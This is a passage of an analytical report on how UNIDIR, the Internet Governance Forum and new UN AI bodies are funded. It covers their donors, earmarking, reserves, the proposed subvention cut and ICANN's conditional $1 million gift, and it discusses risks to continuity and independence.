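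Some duplication is still useful. The United States skipped the June exchanges but still took part in the CCW. Russia missed the 2024 REAIM summit but could speak at the UN. If military AI had only one forum, a dispute over who may attend could stop the whole discussion.

UNIDIR presents its Centre of Excellence as a way to reduce this fragmentation. At the launch in June, Giacomo Persi Paoli argued that relatively few AI initiatives deal with peace and security. The Centre can fairly claim to complement the forums on civilian AI, because it can study the military uses that they exclude.

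The claim is weaker for military AI, where the CCW, REAIM and the General Assembly's own process already compete for the same diplomats' time. UNIDIR supports all three with research, but it has also added a conference and a standing Forum. One participant at Brookings thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions rather than create new frameworks. UNIDIR could do more to coordinate them by publishing a regularly updated comparison of what each forum has agreed on subjects such as human control. Officials who have to miss most of the meetings in Geneva would probably find that more useful than another meeting.

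## Who pays, and how much

UNIDIR spent $13.6 million in 2025 on all its work, from small arms to AI, while the IGF's secretariat spent $1.9 million. Most of the money for both came from European governments and the European Union. The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue depend largely on staff and budgets that the UN already had, so their cost is much harder to establish.

### UNIDIR's income and spending

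UNIDIR uses more than one figure for its 2025 income. Voluntary contributions came to $11.1 million. The subvention and payments from other UN bodies bring the total to about $12.2 million, which UNIDIR's *Funding and support* rounds to $12 million. Interest and other revenue bring it to $12.7 million, down from $14.3 million in 2024. UNIDIR attributes the fall to many states becoming more cautious about funding.

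Spending hardly changed, rising from $13.5 million to $13.6 million. UNIDIR therefore spent about $900,000 more than it received, and covered the difference with money carried over from earlier years. This can happen without financial trouble, because donors often fund projects that last several years. If a government pays in advance for a two-year study, for example, UNIDIR might spend half of the money in the second year.

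More than two thirds of the spending went on people, with $3.2 million for UN staff and $6.2 million for contractors and other experts. UNIDIR hires its researchers through the UN Office for Project Services on contracts that cost less than ordinary UN staff contracts. Travel cost $1.2 million. The UN's Geneva office charged $608,785 for rent, payroll, computing and similar services, up from $484,122 a year earlier. UNIDIR's rent more than doubled, from $60,000 to $130,000.

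Donors also pay for UNIDIR's administration through a charge on their contributions. The usual rate is 13 per cent, but the EU and UN agencies pay 7 per cent, so their money contributes just over half as much to these costs as the same sum from a government. In 2025 the charge raised $1.4 million, which paid for budgeting, fundraising, communications and some of the Geneva office's services. Income from the charge falls when project grants fall, but UNIDIR still has to prepare its accounts.

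Donors decide how UNIDIR can use most of what they give. The table shows how closely they restricted it.

| Type of money | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly earmarked for a project | 59% | 44% |
| Softly earmarked for a programme | 36% | 49% |
| Free of restrictions | 5% | 7% |

The shift from tight to soft earmarking gave UNIDIR more room to choose projects within a programme. But its unrestricted money was only $909,856, enough for less than a month of the institute's work. To respond to a new AI danger that no donor had planned for, UNIDIR would have to start with that sum, its savings or a new appeal.

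### A long donor list with a few large payers

The EU and Germany gave about $4.0 million between them, or 36 per cent of voluntary contributions. With Switzerland, Norway and Italy, the share rises to 61 per cent.

| Donor | 2025 | Recorded for 2026 by the end of March |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | $2,026,287 | $3,222,514 |
| Germany | $1,966,585 | $345,000 |
| Switzerland | $952,639 | $86,110 |
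| Norway | $930,462 | $400,000 |
| Italy | $920,408 | $699,301 |
| United Kingdom | $388,085 | $191,436 |
| Microsoft | $250,000 | $30,000 |
| France | $201,266 | none |
| United States | $149,589 | $100,000 |
| Russia | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| China | $20,000 | none |
| Foundation for the Adaptation of International Geneva | none | $1,200,000 |

The 2026 column covers only three months, and UNIDIR expected more than $4 million in further contributions during the year. It named France, Germany, Norway and Switzerland among the likely sources, so their low figures do not mean they have withdrawn.

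UNIDIR reports 44 donors for 2025, the second-highest number in its history. The list in its accounts reaches 44 only by counting the UN regular budget and three other UN sources. Half of the remaining 40 gave $20,000 or less, including Cameroon ($620) and Sri Lanka ($626). Together these 20 donors provided about $211,000, less than Microsoft gave.

Small gifts still have a purpose. A government that gives even a few hundred dollars publicly associates itself with UNIDIR, and the institute can truthfully say that every UN regional group supports it. But the number of donors is a poor guide to financial security. Losing all 20 small donors would barely affect UNIDIR's voluntary income, while losing Germany would cut it by about a sixth.

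The five permanent members of the Security Council gave UNIDIR $859,000 in total, less than Norway gave. The United Kingdom gave almost 20 times as much as China. UNIDIR stresses that all five have supported it for four years in a row. Their support is politically useful for an institute that wants rivals to trust it, but the money would not keep it running for long.

UNIDIR refunded $299,830 to the United States in 2025, twice what the United States gave for that year, so the net result was about $150,000 going back to Washington. UNIDIR does not give the reason. A refund can be the unspent part of a finished grant, so it does not necessarily indicate a dispute. The United States had contributed another $100,000 by the end of March 2026.

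Microsoft was the only company on UNIDIR's 2025 donor list and its twelfth-largest donor. It gave $250,000, which was about 2 per cent of voluntary contributions and almost exactly as much as the United States and Russia gave together. UNIDIR's accounts do not show what the money paid for, but some of it may have gone to AI work, since Microsoft helped to launch RAISE and co-sponsored the 2026 conference. If so, the company would matter far more to UNIDIR's AI work than to the institute as a whole.

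### The subvention and the proposed cut

The subvention came to about $786,000 in 2025, or 6 per cent of UNIDIR's revenue. Unlike voluntary contributions, it doesn't depend on any one donor's interest in disarmament. UNIDIR received the full amount, but only late in the year.

UNIDIR used it as follows:

- $400,626 for the Director
- $317,956 for the Executive Officer, who manages finance and administration
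- $42,592 for three events in countries outside the OECD
- $17,023 for quarterly briefings to the UN's regional groups

The UN has since applied a 20 per cent cut more widely. UNIDIR is asking for an exemption, because the cut would reduce its subvention to $629,154. The two posts cost $718,582 in 2025, so UNIDIR would have to find about $89,000 elsewhere to keep both, even if it cancelled the events and briefings that the subvention also supports.

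The loss would be about $157,000, or little more than 1 per cent of UNIDIR's spending, so the cut would not threaten the institute by itself. Its effect would be disproportionate, however, because unrestricted money is scarce, and donors who fund a specific project, such as a study of drones, have not agreed to cover core costs such as the Director's salary.

Shortly before the UN's financial crisis worsened in early 2025, an assessment of UNIDIR's needs, called for by the General Assembly, found that the subvention should cover five more positions: a deputy director, three heads of programme and a head of communications and partnerships. UNIDIR considers these positions part of its "irreducible core", but it is now leaving the deputy director's post vacant to save money.

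### How long UNIDIR's reserves would last

UNIDIR expects to balance its budget in 2026 and run a large deficit in 2027. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

| | 2025, actual | 2026, projected | 2027, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance at the start of the year | 11.5 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Revenue | 12.7 | 14.1 | 10.2 |
| Spending | 13.6 | 14.0 | 14.4 |
| Balance at the end of the year | 10.6 | 10.6 | 6.4 |

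In 2027 UNIDIR would spend $4.2 million more than it received. If it ran the same deficit every year after that, the remaining $6.4 million would last until about the middle of 2029. If donors stopped paying, the money would cover a little over five months of work.

UNIDIR would have to act well before the balance reached zero. It aims to keep an operating reserve of 15–20 per cent of its annual budget, which would be $2.2–2.9 million at the 2027 level of spending. It has also set aside $1 million in case it has to end staff contracts unexpectedly, and the UN requires a smaller reserve for administration. If the $6.4 million includes all these reserves, UNIDIR would start to draw on them six to eight months into 2028. Some of the rest may also be committed to projects that donors have already paid for.

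This is a conservative planning case, not a forecast. UNIDIR says funding has become too volatile for past trends to be a good guide. Its earlier caution proved excessive at least once. In January 2026 its trustees received a conservative budget of $12.6 million, but by July it expected to raise and spend about $14 million. UNIDIR would also be very unlikely to keep spending $14.4 million a year if its income stayed near $10 million, and it has said it may need further cost controls in 2027.

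UNIDIR expects voluntary contributions to rise by $2.0 million in 2026. The increase in EU money and the $1.2 million from the Geneva foundation together exceed that, so contributions from all other sources would fall slightly. If the foundation's gift is a one-off and the EU gives less in 2027, most of the expected improvement will disappear.

UNIDIR may also have been optimistic about how much it will receive from the UN itself. It projected $771,000 in both 2026 and 2027 for the item that includes the subvention, so it seems to have assumed that it would avoid most or all of the 20 per cent cut.

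On its fundraising page, UNIDIR gives a larger figure of $16.9 million for its 2026 "funding needs", which matches the more ambitious of the two budgets for the year. The extra money would let it do more of its planned work, but it could keep operating on much less.

### Who pays for the Centre of Excellence

UNIDIR's accounts and projections have no separate line for the Centre or RAISE, so an outsider cannot tell how much the institute spends on AI.

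Staff numbers give a rough estimate of what UNIDIR spends on AI. The Security and Technology Programme, which supplies the Centre's team, had the equivalent of 20.5 full-time positions in 2025, more than any other UNIDIR programme. If costs were proportional to research staff, the programme would cost about $4 million a year. But it also works on cyber security and quantum computing, so only part of this would go to AI. The estimate leaves out AI work elsewhere in the institute, such as studies of AI's effect on biological weapons.

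Italy is the clearest example of a government that says it has paid for the Centre. *Italy among the donor countries of the new Centre of Excellence* (2026), by Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, describes the country as a founding member but does not give a sum. UNIDIR had recorded $699,301 from Italy for 2026 by the end of March, but that total covers all of Italy's support for the institute, so it can't be taken as Italy's payment to the Centre.

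The same problem applies to the $1.2 million from the Foundation for the Adaptation of International Geneva, the largest contribution UNIDIR received in 2025 after those from the EU and Germany. UNIDIR does not state what the money was for. It appeared in the accounts a few months before the Centre opened in Geneva, so a connection is plausible. But the foundation could equally have wanted to help a Geneva institute through a difficult period, with no particular interest in AI.

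Robin Geiss's statement in October that all five major nuclear powers had funded the Centre is also hard to confirm. In its accounts, UNIDIR says only that all five supported the institute as a whole in 2025, before the Centre existed. By the end of March 2026, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had given money for that year, but China and France had not.

The two statements can both be true. China and France may have paid later in the year, and a contribution to UNIDIR's existing work on AI might now count as support for the Centre. The published figures show that each of the five has helped to pay for UNIDIR, but not that China or the United States chose to pay for a new centre on military AI, which would be a much stronger sign of political support.

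The Centre's other known partners give very different amounts. Switzerland, which helped launch the Centre's Forum, gave UNIDIR nearly $1 million in 2025. Pakistan, the other partner at the launch, gave $5,000. Pakistan's support is mainly diplomatic, and may still be valuable for a body that needs developing countries to take part.

### The IGF's trust fund

The UN's economic and social affairs department runs the trust fund that pays for the IGF's secretariat. The secretariat receives no money from the UN regular budget, as the IGF explains to potential donors. The UN's finance division certified the 2025 figures in the IGF's *Interim Statement of Income and Expenditure* (2026).

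The fund received $2.5 million, of which $2.4 million was voluntary contributions and the rest was investment income. The secretariat spent $1.9 million. Staff cost $1.2 million, travel $377,000 and grants $93,000. Another $219,000, or 13 per cent of the fund's direct costs, went to the UN for administration. After exchange-rate gains and a deduction for unpaid pledges, the fund had $3.25 million available at the end of the year.

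At the 2025 rate of spending, that would last about 20 months without any new income. The IGF is in a stronger position than two years earlier, when it had about $1.65 million, according to BTW Media. Its annual spending has risen by about 70 per cent since 2023 but remains well below the $2.8 million a year that the UN planned for 2017–2025.

The IGF tries to keep at least $1 million in reserve because most donors promise money for only one year at a time. That amount covered about a year of its work in 2023, but would now cover about six months.

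Donors gave the following amounts in 2025, according to the IGF:

| Donor | 2025 contribution |
|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $500,000 |
| Finland | $449,120 |
| Norway | $250,000 |
| European Commission | $230,684 |
| GIZ, Germany's development agency | $224,322 |
| Netherlands | $114,242 |
| Internet Society Foundation | $100,000 |
| Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation | $100,000 |
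| Five other donors | $187,844 |

These amounts total $2.16 million, about $270,000 less than the voluntary contributions in the certified statement. The IGF separately lists gifts to a fund for participants from developing countries, and these gifts may account for some or all of the difference.

European governments, GIZ and the European Commission provided 59 per cent of the listed money. No government outside Europe appears in the 2025 figures. The United States has given the IGF $700,000, all of it in 2013 and 2014. Finland has given the most since the IGF began, at $2.7 million, followed by the European Commission at $2.6 million.

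Technology companies gave very little directly. TikTok contributed $17,864 and AT&T $15,000, together 1.5 per cent of the 2025 total. Microsoft has given the IGF $150,000 since 2006, less than it gave UNIDIR in 2025 alone. Of the two institutions, Microsoft therefore mainly funds UNIDIR, where the discussions on security are smaller and more specialised.

Company money can also reach the forum indirectly. IGFSA, an association that raises money for the IGF, says it has handled some substantial private-sector contributions. The IGF's accounts list the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages charitable funds for other people and companies, as the largest donor in 2025, but do not show who originally provided the $500,000. The accounts would be more informative if they also named the original donor.

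The fund would still have covered its 2025 spending without that $500,000, but only just. By early February, Germany had given $1.17 million for 2026, enough for more than half a year at the 2025 rate of spending. That is more than the roughly $750,000 it had previously paid into the main fund since 2016, including payments through GIZ.

The IGF has not yet published how it plans to spend money under its permanent mandate. Its financial documents page lists the project document for the new phase as "To be provided". The previous document set out staffing and activities for a phase that ended in 2025. Until the new document is published, donors cannot easily judge whether current income is enough for the stronger secretariat that governments have requested.

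### What the host country pays

Contributions to the trust fund do not show the full cost of the IGF, because the host government pays for most of the annual meeting. BTW Media lists venues, security, local staff, technology and interpretation among the host's expenses. The host agrees these arrangements with the UN, but its spending does not appear alongside the other contributions.

There is no published total for Norway's support in 2025 to use in a comparison. Its $250,000 payment to the trust fund, the first since 2006, was separate from its duties as host. Hosting a meeting for thousands of people could easily have cost several times more. Kenya, which is not on the trust fund's donor list, will host the meeting in Nairobi this month and so may become one of the IGF's largest supporters in 2026.

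Participants also bear costs. Governments pay for their delegates' travel, companies give employees time to organise sessions, and charities use grants from other donors to attend. No one can reliably total these costs, but they affect who can take part. A large company can send the same person every year, while a small civil society group may have to raise money for each trip.

Some donors try to reduce that inequality by paying for people from poorer countries to attend. Japan gave $550,000 for particular purposes in 2023, and Germany has made a large contribution for participants from developing countries. According to BTW Media, the secretariat supported 202 people across IGF activities in 2025, including 130 who attended the annual meeting. If donors had not earmarked this money, it might have gone to salaries.

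### ICANN's million dollars

ICANN, the domain name organisation, gave the IGF only $30,000 in 2025. Its one-time contribution of $1 million in 2026 equals about two thirds of everything it had given since 2006. ICANN's *Board Activities and Meetings* lists the proposal among the routine items for the board's meeting on 3 May. ICANN announced the contribution publicly on 8 June, and Atohoun (2026) shared the news with an African mailing list the same day in *ICANN Announces US$ 1 Million Contribution to Support the Internet Governance Forum*.

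ICANN presented the gift as a response to the IGF's new permanent status. CADE's *ICANN commits US$1 million to support long-term future of Internet Governance Forum* lists the gift's purposes, which include administration, training, contact with governments of developing countries and preparation for future debates. In a staff digest, ICANN (2026) also said the money would strengthen the secretariat's "administrative stability".

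The board attached conditions when it authorised the payment. According to BTW Media's account of the resolution, ICANN wanted assurances that:

1. the IGF would use the money only to run its secretariat
2. the IGF would ask for consent before using it for anything else
3. the UN would charge the lowest possible rate for administration
4. none of the money would support a proposed advocacy role that ICANN considered outside its own mission

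The condition on administration could leave the secretariat about $50,000 more for its work. If the UN charged its usual 13 per cent on top of direct costs, about $115,000 of ICANN's $1 million would go on administration. At 7 per cent, the rate UNIDIR applies to EU money, the figure would be about $65,000.

The other conditions are harder to assess. ICANN's board must ensure that ICANN's spending serves its mission, and paying for staff leaves the IGF free to choose its topics. But the ban on one activity shows that even a general gift to a secretariat can restrict what the secretariat does. ICANN also has a direct interest in the IGF, where governments and others debate how the domain name system should work.

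The board took the $1 million from an expected surplus. It made the payment conditional on satisfactory terms, so its approval does not prove that the money arrived. The IGF's donor table would not show the payment because it was last updated in February, before the decision. Publishing the final agreement would show which conditions the UN accepted.

If the whole sum arrives, ICANN and Germany together will have given about $2.2 million for 2026, more than the secretariat spent in 2025. That would leave the IGF comfortably funded for now. But ICANN has promised nothing beyond this contribution, and the money is for the secretariat. IGFSA thanked ICANN but pointed out that the national and regional forums also need support.

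### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The Panel and the Dialogue are funded differently. The UN Secretariat has to support them from existing resources, so officials with other duties can organise meetings or help draft a report, and their salaries would stay in their departments' budgets. Some of the cost therefore probably falls on the compulsory contributions from all members, including the United States, which opposed the Panel's appointment.

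This arrangement gives the two bodies neither guaranteed funding of their own nor a reserve they can manage. It also makes their full cost hard to see, because that cost includes time officials spend on the Panel's meetings or on organising the Dialogue, which may never be invoiced.

Voluntary contributions to the two bodies must be public, but it remains unclear who has contributed so far, or how much. Disclosure matters particularly for the Panel, because it assesses the products of companies that could become its donors. A table like the IGF's, which lists even a single $500 gift, would be an easy way to meet the disclosure rule.

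### The four bodies compared

The IGF's income is about a fifth of UNIDIR's, but its available balance would last roughly twice as long at 2025 spending rates. The comparison is approximate because some of UNIDIR's balance belongs to projects already under way and the IGF's figures exclude its host's costs. RAISE and the Centre of Excellence fall under UNIDIR.

| Body | Yearly income | Voluntary share | Largest donors | Reserve |
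|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIDIR | $12.7 million in 2025 | 87%; the subvention adds 6% | EU, Germany, Switzerland | $10.6 million balance, or about 9 months of spending |
| IGF secretariat | $2.5 million in 2025 | 96%; the rest is investment income | Silicon Valley Community Foundation, Finland, Norway | $3.25 million available, or about 20 months of spending |
| Scientific Panel | Unclear; uses existing UN resources | Unclear | Unclear | None known |
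| Global Dialogue | Unclear; uses existing UN resources | Unclear | Unclear | None known |

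## What voluntary funding does to continuity and independence

Voluntary funding has let UNIDIR grow from 19 staff in 2018 to the equivalent of 77 full-time positions in 2025. Donors pay for all but two of those positions, including every AI research position, and UNIDIR cannot promise its researchers a job for longer than the money lasts.

### How yearly, restricted gifts shape a forum

Suppose a government pays UNIDIR for a two-year study of AI in air defence. UNIDIR hires a researcher, who spends the first year getting to know the diplomats and engineers involved. In the second year, the researcher has to write the study while looking for the next grant. A new donor offers money for a different subject. The study stays online, but nobody has time to update it or check whether any defence ministry used it.

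UNIDIR's staffing reflects some of these pressures. When its income fell in 2025, UNIDIR stopped creating posts, offered shorter contracts for vacant ones and allowed only essential travel. It is leaving the Deputy Director's post vacant and has added a more junior, temporary post to help the Director. Its liaison post in New York, where the First Committee meets, has been empty since mid-2023. A temporary officer and the head of the Security and Technology Programme are covering that work in 2026.

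UNIDIR also says the falling value of its researchers' pay makes it harder to keep the best people. The researchers are contractors with salaries fixed in dollars, while those in Geneva pay their rent in Swiss francs. They received small rises from 2023 to 2025, but UNIDIR has not budgeted for one in 2026. A forum like RAISE depends on personal contacts, so when a researcher leaves, it loses their contacts as well as their writing.

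None of this reduced UNIDIR's output in 2025, because the institute still had money from earlier years. Multi-year grants can make up for a year of low funding, but they can also delay its effects.

The IGF has had larger swings. According to BTW Media, contributions in 2016 covered well under half of the secretariat's spending, and spending fell by about 30 per cent the following year. Money also limits how many subjects the IGF can work on between annual meetings. BTW Media reports that the IGF's progress report for 2025 gave a lack of resources as the reason for supporting only four working groups, although participants wanted more. The IGF lists them as policy networks on AI, meaningful access and internet fragmentation, and a forum on cybersecurity practice. Two of the four dealt with AI or cybersecurity, but outsiders cannot tell which other groups would have existed with more money.

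The national and regional forums are even more fragile. At a session recorded in Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #222 IGF Support Association* (2025), Amrita Choudhury of IGFSA said that most of them rely on volunteers and have no secretariat, so "if one person goes, the show kind of becomes shaky". Sandra Hoferichter, who has organised the European forum for almost 20 years, called this way of working unsustainable.

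Restricted money also affects which subjects a forum takes up. In its report on 2023, UNIDIR said that unrestricted money often pays for research in new areas that lack funding, and called the decline in this money a risk to the institute's autonomy. The unrestricted share was 6 per cent that year and has barely risen since. Staff learn what donors will support and write proposals to match, even without instructions from donors. This effect is hard to document because an idea that nobody wants to fund may never reach a proposal.

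Follow-up is easy to cut because it produces no new event or publication. *Cut to the Quick* (Hendra, 2026) lists monitoring of results among the main capacities that UN development bodies have lost to recent cuts. The slow start to UNIDIR's AI lexicon might be an example of the same problem, but the institute has not explained the delay.

### What research on earmarking has found

UNIDIR depends on earmarked money more than the UN as a whole does. *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations* (Graham, 2024) reports that donors earmarked 61 per cent of all UN funding in 2021. At UNIDIR, 93 per cent of funding was earmarked in 2025, although more than half of that was only softly earmarked.

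Most research on the effects of voluntary funding concerns aid. *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023) covers 7,571 projects approved between 1990 and 2020 by the World Bank, three regional development banks and a UN agricultural fund. Its hypothesis was that earmarking would make projects worse, because staff would spend more time raising money and reporting to donors and less time solving problems on the ground.

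To test this, they compared earmarked projects with those paid for from core funds, adjusting for country, sector and year. Their main measure was each organisation's performance on its own part of the work, which its evaluators rated from 1 to 6. Earmarked World Bank projects scored 0.06 points lower on average and, in data on roughly 3,100 projects, cost about 1.5 times as much to supervise.

Heinzel and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that donors earmark money for favourite projects that would have gone badly anyway. They used differences in how often donors earmark money for different types of loan, and again found lower performance and higher costs.

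The study is weaker than its size suggests. The difference in performance was statistically clear only for the World Bank and the African Development Bank, and the agricultural fund's result was in the opposite direction. Earmarking seems to have made the organisations' work harder and more expensive, but the study did not find that it worsened project outcomes.

Ihl, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Core and Earmarked Funding in Multilateral Development Cooperation*, reviewed 36 publications on the subject. They describe earmarked projects themselves as about 1.5 times as expensive, although the original figure covers only supervision. Other findings in their review are closer to UNIDIR's situation:

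- An analysis of 15 UN agencies from 2002 to 2015 found that earmarked money increased the number of staff but reduced the share with permanent contracts.
- A study of 64 performance assessments linked earmarking to worse internal processes, such as planning, but not to worse outcomes.
- Interviews with officials suggested that organisations often use core money to cover the administrative costs of earmarked projects.

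The review also found evidence in favour of some earmarking. Softly earmarked money did better than tightly earmarked money on efficiency and coordination. Earmarks can also push an organisation to work on a neglected part of its mandate, such as climate change. The same may have happened with military AI at UNIDIR, since several governments and Microsoft wanted work on it.

These findings apply only partly to dialogue forums. The extra paperwork probably carries over, because every grant needs its own proposal, accounts and report. The link with short contracts probably does too, although UNIDIR also uses contractors because they cost less and because the Secretary-General recommended it. The results on economic growth and project ratings do not carry over, because a road project has a budget and a finished road to assess, whereas a roundtable may produce trust between two officials that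 matters years later. Losing staff could do more damage to a roundtable than to a road project, but none of this research measured forums like RAISE or the IGF.

### Do donors sway conclusions?

Daugirdas (2021) argues in *Funding Global Governance* that earmarked gifts from governments are riskiest for work that sets standards or judges how states behave. The argument is legal rather than statistical, but it includes one unusually clear case. In 2016 Saudi Arabia threatened to cut funding for UN counter-terrorism and relief programmes unless Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon removed the coalition it led in Yemen from a list of parties that had committed grave violations against children. Ban gave way and publicly cited the risk that countries would stop funding many UN programmes.

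Dependence on voluntary money does not always stop a UN body from criticising governments. The head of the UN human rights office often criticises them, though voluntary contributions made up 63 per cent of the office's budget in 2019. The World Health Organization (WHO) relied on voluntary contributions even more and largely avoided criticising governments in public. Daugirdas thinks this reliance may help explain WHO's restraint, but the two bodies also have different jobs.

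UNIDIR mostly does the first kind of work, but its planned guidelines for companies are a voluntary standard. Microsoft is helping to write them while also funding UNIDIR and taking part in RAISE. The company could use this position to keep an unwelcome subject off the agenda or to soften a duty that would cost it business.

There is no public evidence that company funding has influenced RAISE's recommendations. The RAISE brief recommended ways to verify compliance, as well as guidelines for buying AI, and both could create more work for suppliers. Microsoft's Michael Karimian has also urged companies to turn away military customers in some cases. But a large company might welcome demanding rules if smaller competitors would struggle to follow them. Successive drafts of the guidelines, with a record of who asked for each change, would be better evidence.

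Governments have a similar opportunity. The six states named as preferring a non-binding agreement on autonomous weapons at the CCW in November gave UNIDIR about $3.0 million in 2025, almost two thirds of it from Germany. The seven that proposed treaty negotiations gave about $350,000, nearly all from Ireland. The United States and Russia, which also resisted binding rules, together gave about $250,000. If UNIDIR strongly recommended a treaty, it would disagree with some of its largest donors.

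However, much of this money pays for work on subjects such as small arms and nuclear weapons. The RAISE brief left open whether states should agree on norms or a treaty. An impartial institute might do this to keep rival states participating, but so might an institute afraid of losing funding.

| Case | What is known | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia and the UN's list, 2016 | Saudi Arabia made a threat, Ban changed the decision and Ban explained why | Influence on a conclusion |
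| ICANN's gift to the IGF, 2026 | ICANN asked the IGF not to spend the money on one proposed activity | An attempt to limit activities, but not conclusions |
| The IGF's four working groups, 2025 | Scarce money limited the number and the advisory group chose the subjects | An effect of scarcity, not of a donor's wishes |
| Microsoft and RAISE | Microsoft funds UNIDIR, takes part in RAISE and helps to draft guidelines | An opportunity for influence |
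| States that resist a weapons treaty | They give UNIDIR far more than the treaty's sponsors do | An opportunity for influence |

Comparing how UNIDIR treats donors and other states could help reveal donor influence. In 2025 it published a pilot study of security spending in Kenya, which was not on its donor list that year. The study found irregular reporting and a lack of openness. A similarly frank study of a donor such as Germany or South Korea would suggest that donors get no special protection, while a long run of critical studies covering only non-donors would be a warning sign.

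### What safeguards can and cannot prevent

UN rules somewhat limit donors' influence. The IGF has its common fund and published criteria for choosing sessions, while UNIDIR has its trustees and guiding principles for dealing with companies and foundations. UN bodies also turn down money for projects outside their mandates. The Global Observatory's *Beyond Trump* (2026) gives this as one reason far-right governments in 37 donor countries spent about 30 per cent less on international organisations than other governments did between 1990 and 2020. Refusing such money protects a body's purpose, but the body can lose a donor after an election.

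The rules leave room for conflicts of interest. According to BTW Media, the IGF expects the advisory group's members to seek funding as well as help set the programme. A member who hopes a company will donate again could score that company's proposal generously without being asked.

WHO has a stricter rule for companies and does not accept their money or other contributions for its work on standards. A similar rule at UNIDIR would stop Microsoft from paying for the industry guidelines and might restrict the unpaid help Microsoft could give. UNIDIR would still need companies' technical knowledge, but it could get that through consultations open to all of them. WHO has no such rule for governments, so its staff deal with risky gifts from states case by case.

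Having many donors also helps, because the institute can then survive the loss of any one of them. But it cannot prevent pressure from several large donors who want the same thing. WHO managers try to avoid relying on one donor to fund a standard, but WHO does not publish enough detail for outsiders to check whether they succeed.

Published accounts have the same weakness. The UNIDIR and IGF donor lists show how much each donor gave, but not what it asked for in return. Daugirdas also warns that if organisations regulate written conditions more tightly, donors may make more demands informally. Accounts also cannot show whether a researcher left out a sentence to avoid annoying a funder.

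Short contracts weaken these safeguards. People who expect to leave soon have less reason to challenge a gift that could harm the organisation years later, and less time to learn its unwritten rules. Daugirdas therefore proposes written rules, which could ban certain conditions on gifts, set a minimum number of donors for a project, cap any one donor's share and require public disclosure of earmarks. Donors might respond by taking their money to an organisation with fewer rules.

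### Why compulsory funding is insecure too

The usual remedy is to pay for more of this work from the UN regular budget. At a 2025 session, Vint Cerf, who chairs the IGF's Leadership Panel, wanted most of the forum's money to come from that budget. Markus Kummer, a former head of the IGF secretariat, pointed out at the same session that the UN budget was "under severe attack".

Budget cuts soon supported Kummer's view. On 30 December 2025 the General Assembly approved a budget of $3.45 billion for 2026 and abolished 2,900 posts, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The budget was $270 million, or about 7 per cent, smaller than in 2025. Hendra, a former senior UN official, puts the reduction at 9 per cent.

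Unpaid dues are a bigger problem than the cut. Member states owed the regular budget almost $1.6 billion at the start of December 2025, and in January 2026 the Secretary-General warned of "imminent financial collapse". By mid-2026, the United States alone owed about $2 billion. It told the UN that it aimed to pay a large part of its 2026 dues if the Secretary-General carried out nine reforms, which makes these compulsory dues look a lot like a voluntary contribution with conditions.

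In 2025, UNIDIR received its subvention late. Voluntary gifts covered most of its costs in the meantime, and Daugirdas counts this protection against unpaid dues as an advantage of voluntary funding. The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue may be more exposed, because they depend on Secretariat staff and the Secretariat is losing posts.

The Secretary-General's UN80 Initiative is meant to make the UN more efficient by finding savings, reviewing mandates and changing its structure. Hendra argues that cuts are outpacing the reforms, so UN bodies lose whichever staff they can no longer afford instead of those they need least.

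The reform raises a question about UNIDIR's independence. The institute says it is ready for closer "strategic alignment" with UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, as long as it keeps the autonomy its statute grants. The two already run a course for diplomats together, and sharing more events or services could save money. But UNODA is part of the Secretariat and has to serve all member states in official talks, while UNIDIR is free to recommend policies that some states dislike. If UNODA gained a say in what UNIDIR studies or publishes, diplomats could lose one of the few sources of such advice inside the UN.

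A full merger would presumably need the General Assembly's approval, since the Assembly adopted UNIDIR's statute. Closer everyday coordination would not need that approval, so any gradual loss of autonomy is harder to notice.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it would fix | What it would not fix | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year pooled gifts | Constant fundraising and donors' control over topics | Donors could still leave when an agreement ends | Each donor, and often its parliament |
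| A larger subvention | Vacant senior posts | Late dues and most research costs | The General Assembly |
| Bigger reserves | Late payments and short gaps | A lasting fall in income | The institution's managers and overseers, and donors willing to give unrestricted money |
| An endowment | Insecure pay for a few core posts | Most research costs | One or more very rich donors, and the UN |

Pooled gifts over several years would probably do the most for continuity and independence. When donors put money into a common fund, no single government or company can claim a project as its own. Ihl and colleagues cite loosely restricted, multi-year Swedish funding that let UN agencies plan ahead. The IGF has a common fund, but most donors pledge money for only one year. Most of UNIDIR's money comes with restrictions, though it signed six new multi-year agreements in 2023.

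It is hard to persuade donors to give flexible money. WHO created a category of gifts that its Director-General could spend freely, but it attracted only 4 per cent of voluntary contributions in 2016–17. The UN Environment Programme suggested a voluntary amount for each country, which worked well at first but less well later. Flexible money can also be cut in a crisis. According to Hendra, core contributions to the UN's development work fell by 27 per cent in 2025, the largest yearly drop on record. Programme-level earmarks that last three or four years may be the most flexible funding that many governments will accept.

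A larger subvention would be a good way to pay for UNIDIR's leadership posts, because project donors have little reason to fund them. The five extra posts identified in the 2024 assessment would probably cost less than $1.8 million a year, judging by the cost of the two that the subvention already covers. That is only about 0.05 per cent of the UN's 2026 budget, but a request for new posts would reach the Assembly just after it abolished 2,900 others, and UNIDIR is currently trying to protect the money it has.

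Reserves are the easiest remedy to start because they need no vote by member states, but they are slow to build. UNIDIR can fund its operating reserve only from unrestricted money and the interest on it, and it receives few gifts of that kind. Saving this money also leaves UNIDIR less to spend on new dangers that no donor has noticed.

An endowment is a large sum that an institution invests so that it can live on the returns. If UNIDIR spent 4 per cent of its endowment each year, it would need about $18 million to pay for its two core posts and about $280 million to replace its voluntary contributions. The media owner Ted Turner announced a larger gift to the UN, of $1 billion, in 1997. An endowment would free UNIDIR from yearly appeals, but the founding donor could set terms that lasted for decades. Technology companies could easily afford to fund one, but they would be the most awkward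 donors because UNIDIR writes guidelines on military AI.

More secure funding would not by itself let outsiders see what donors had asked for. UNIDIR and the IGF could publish the purpose and conditions of every gift now, at little cost. The IGF already posts a blank donor agreement online. In UNIDIR's case, the signed agreements would show whether Microsoft is paying for the guidelines it is helping to write.
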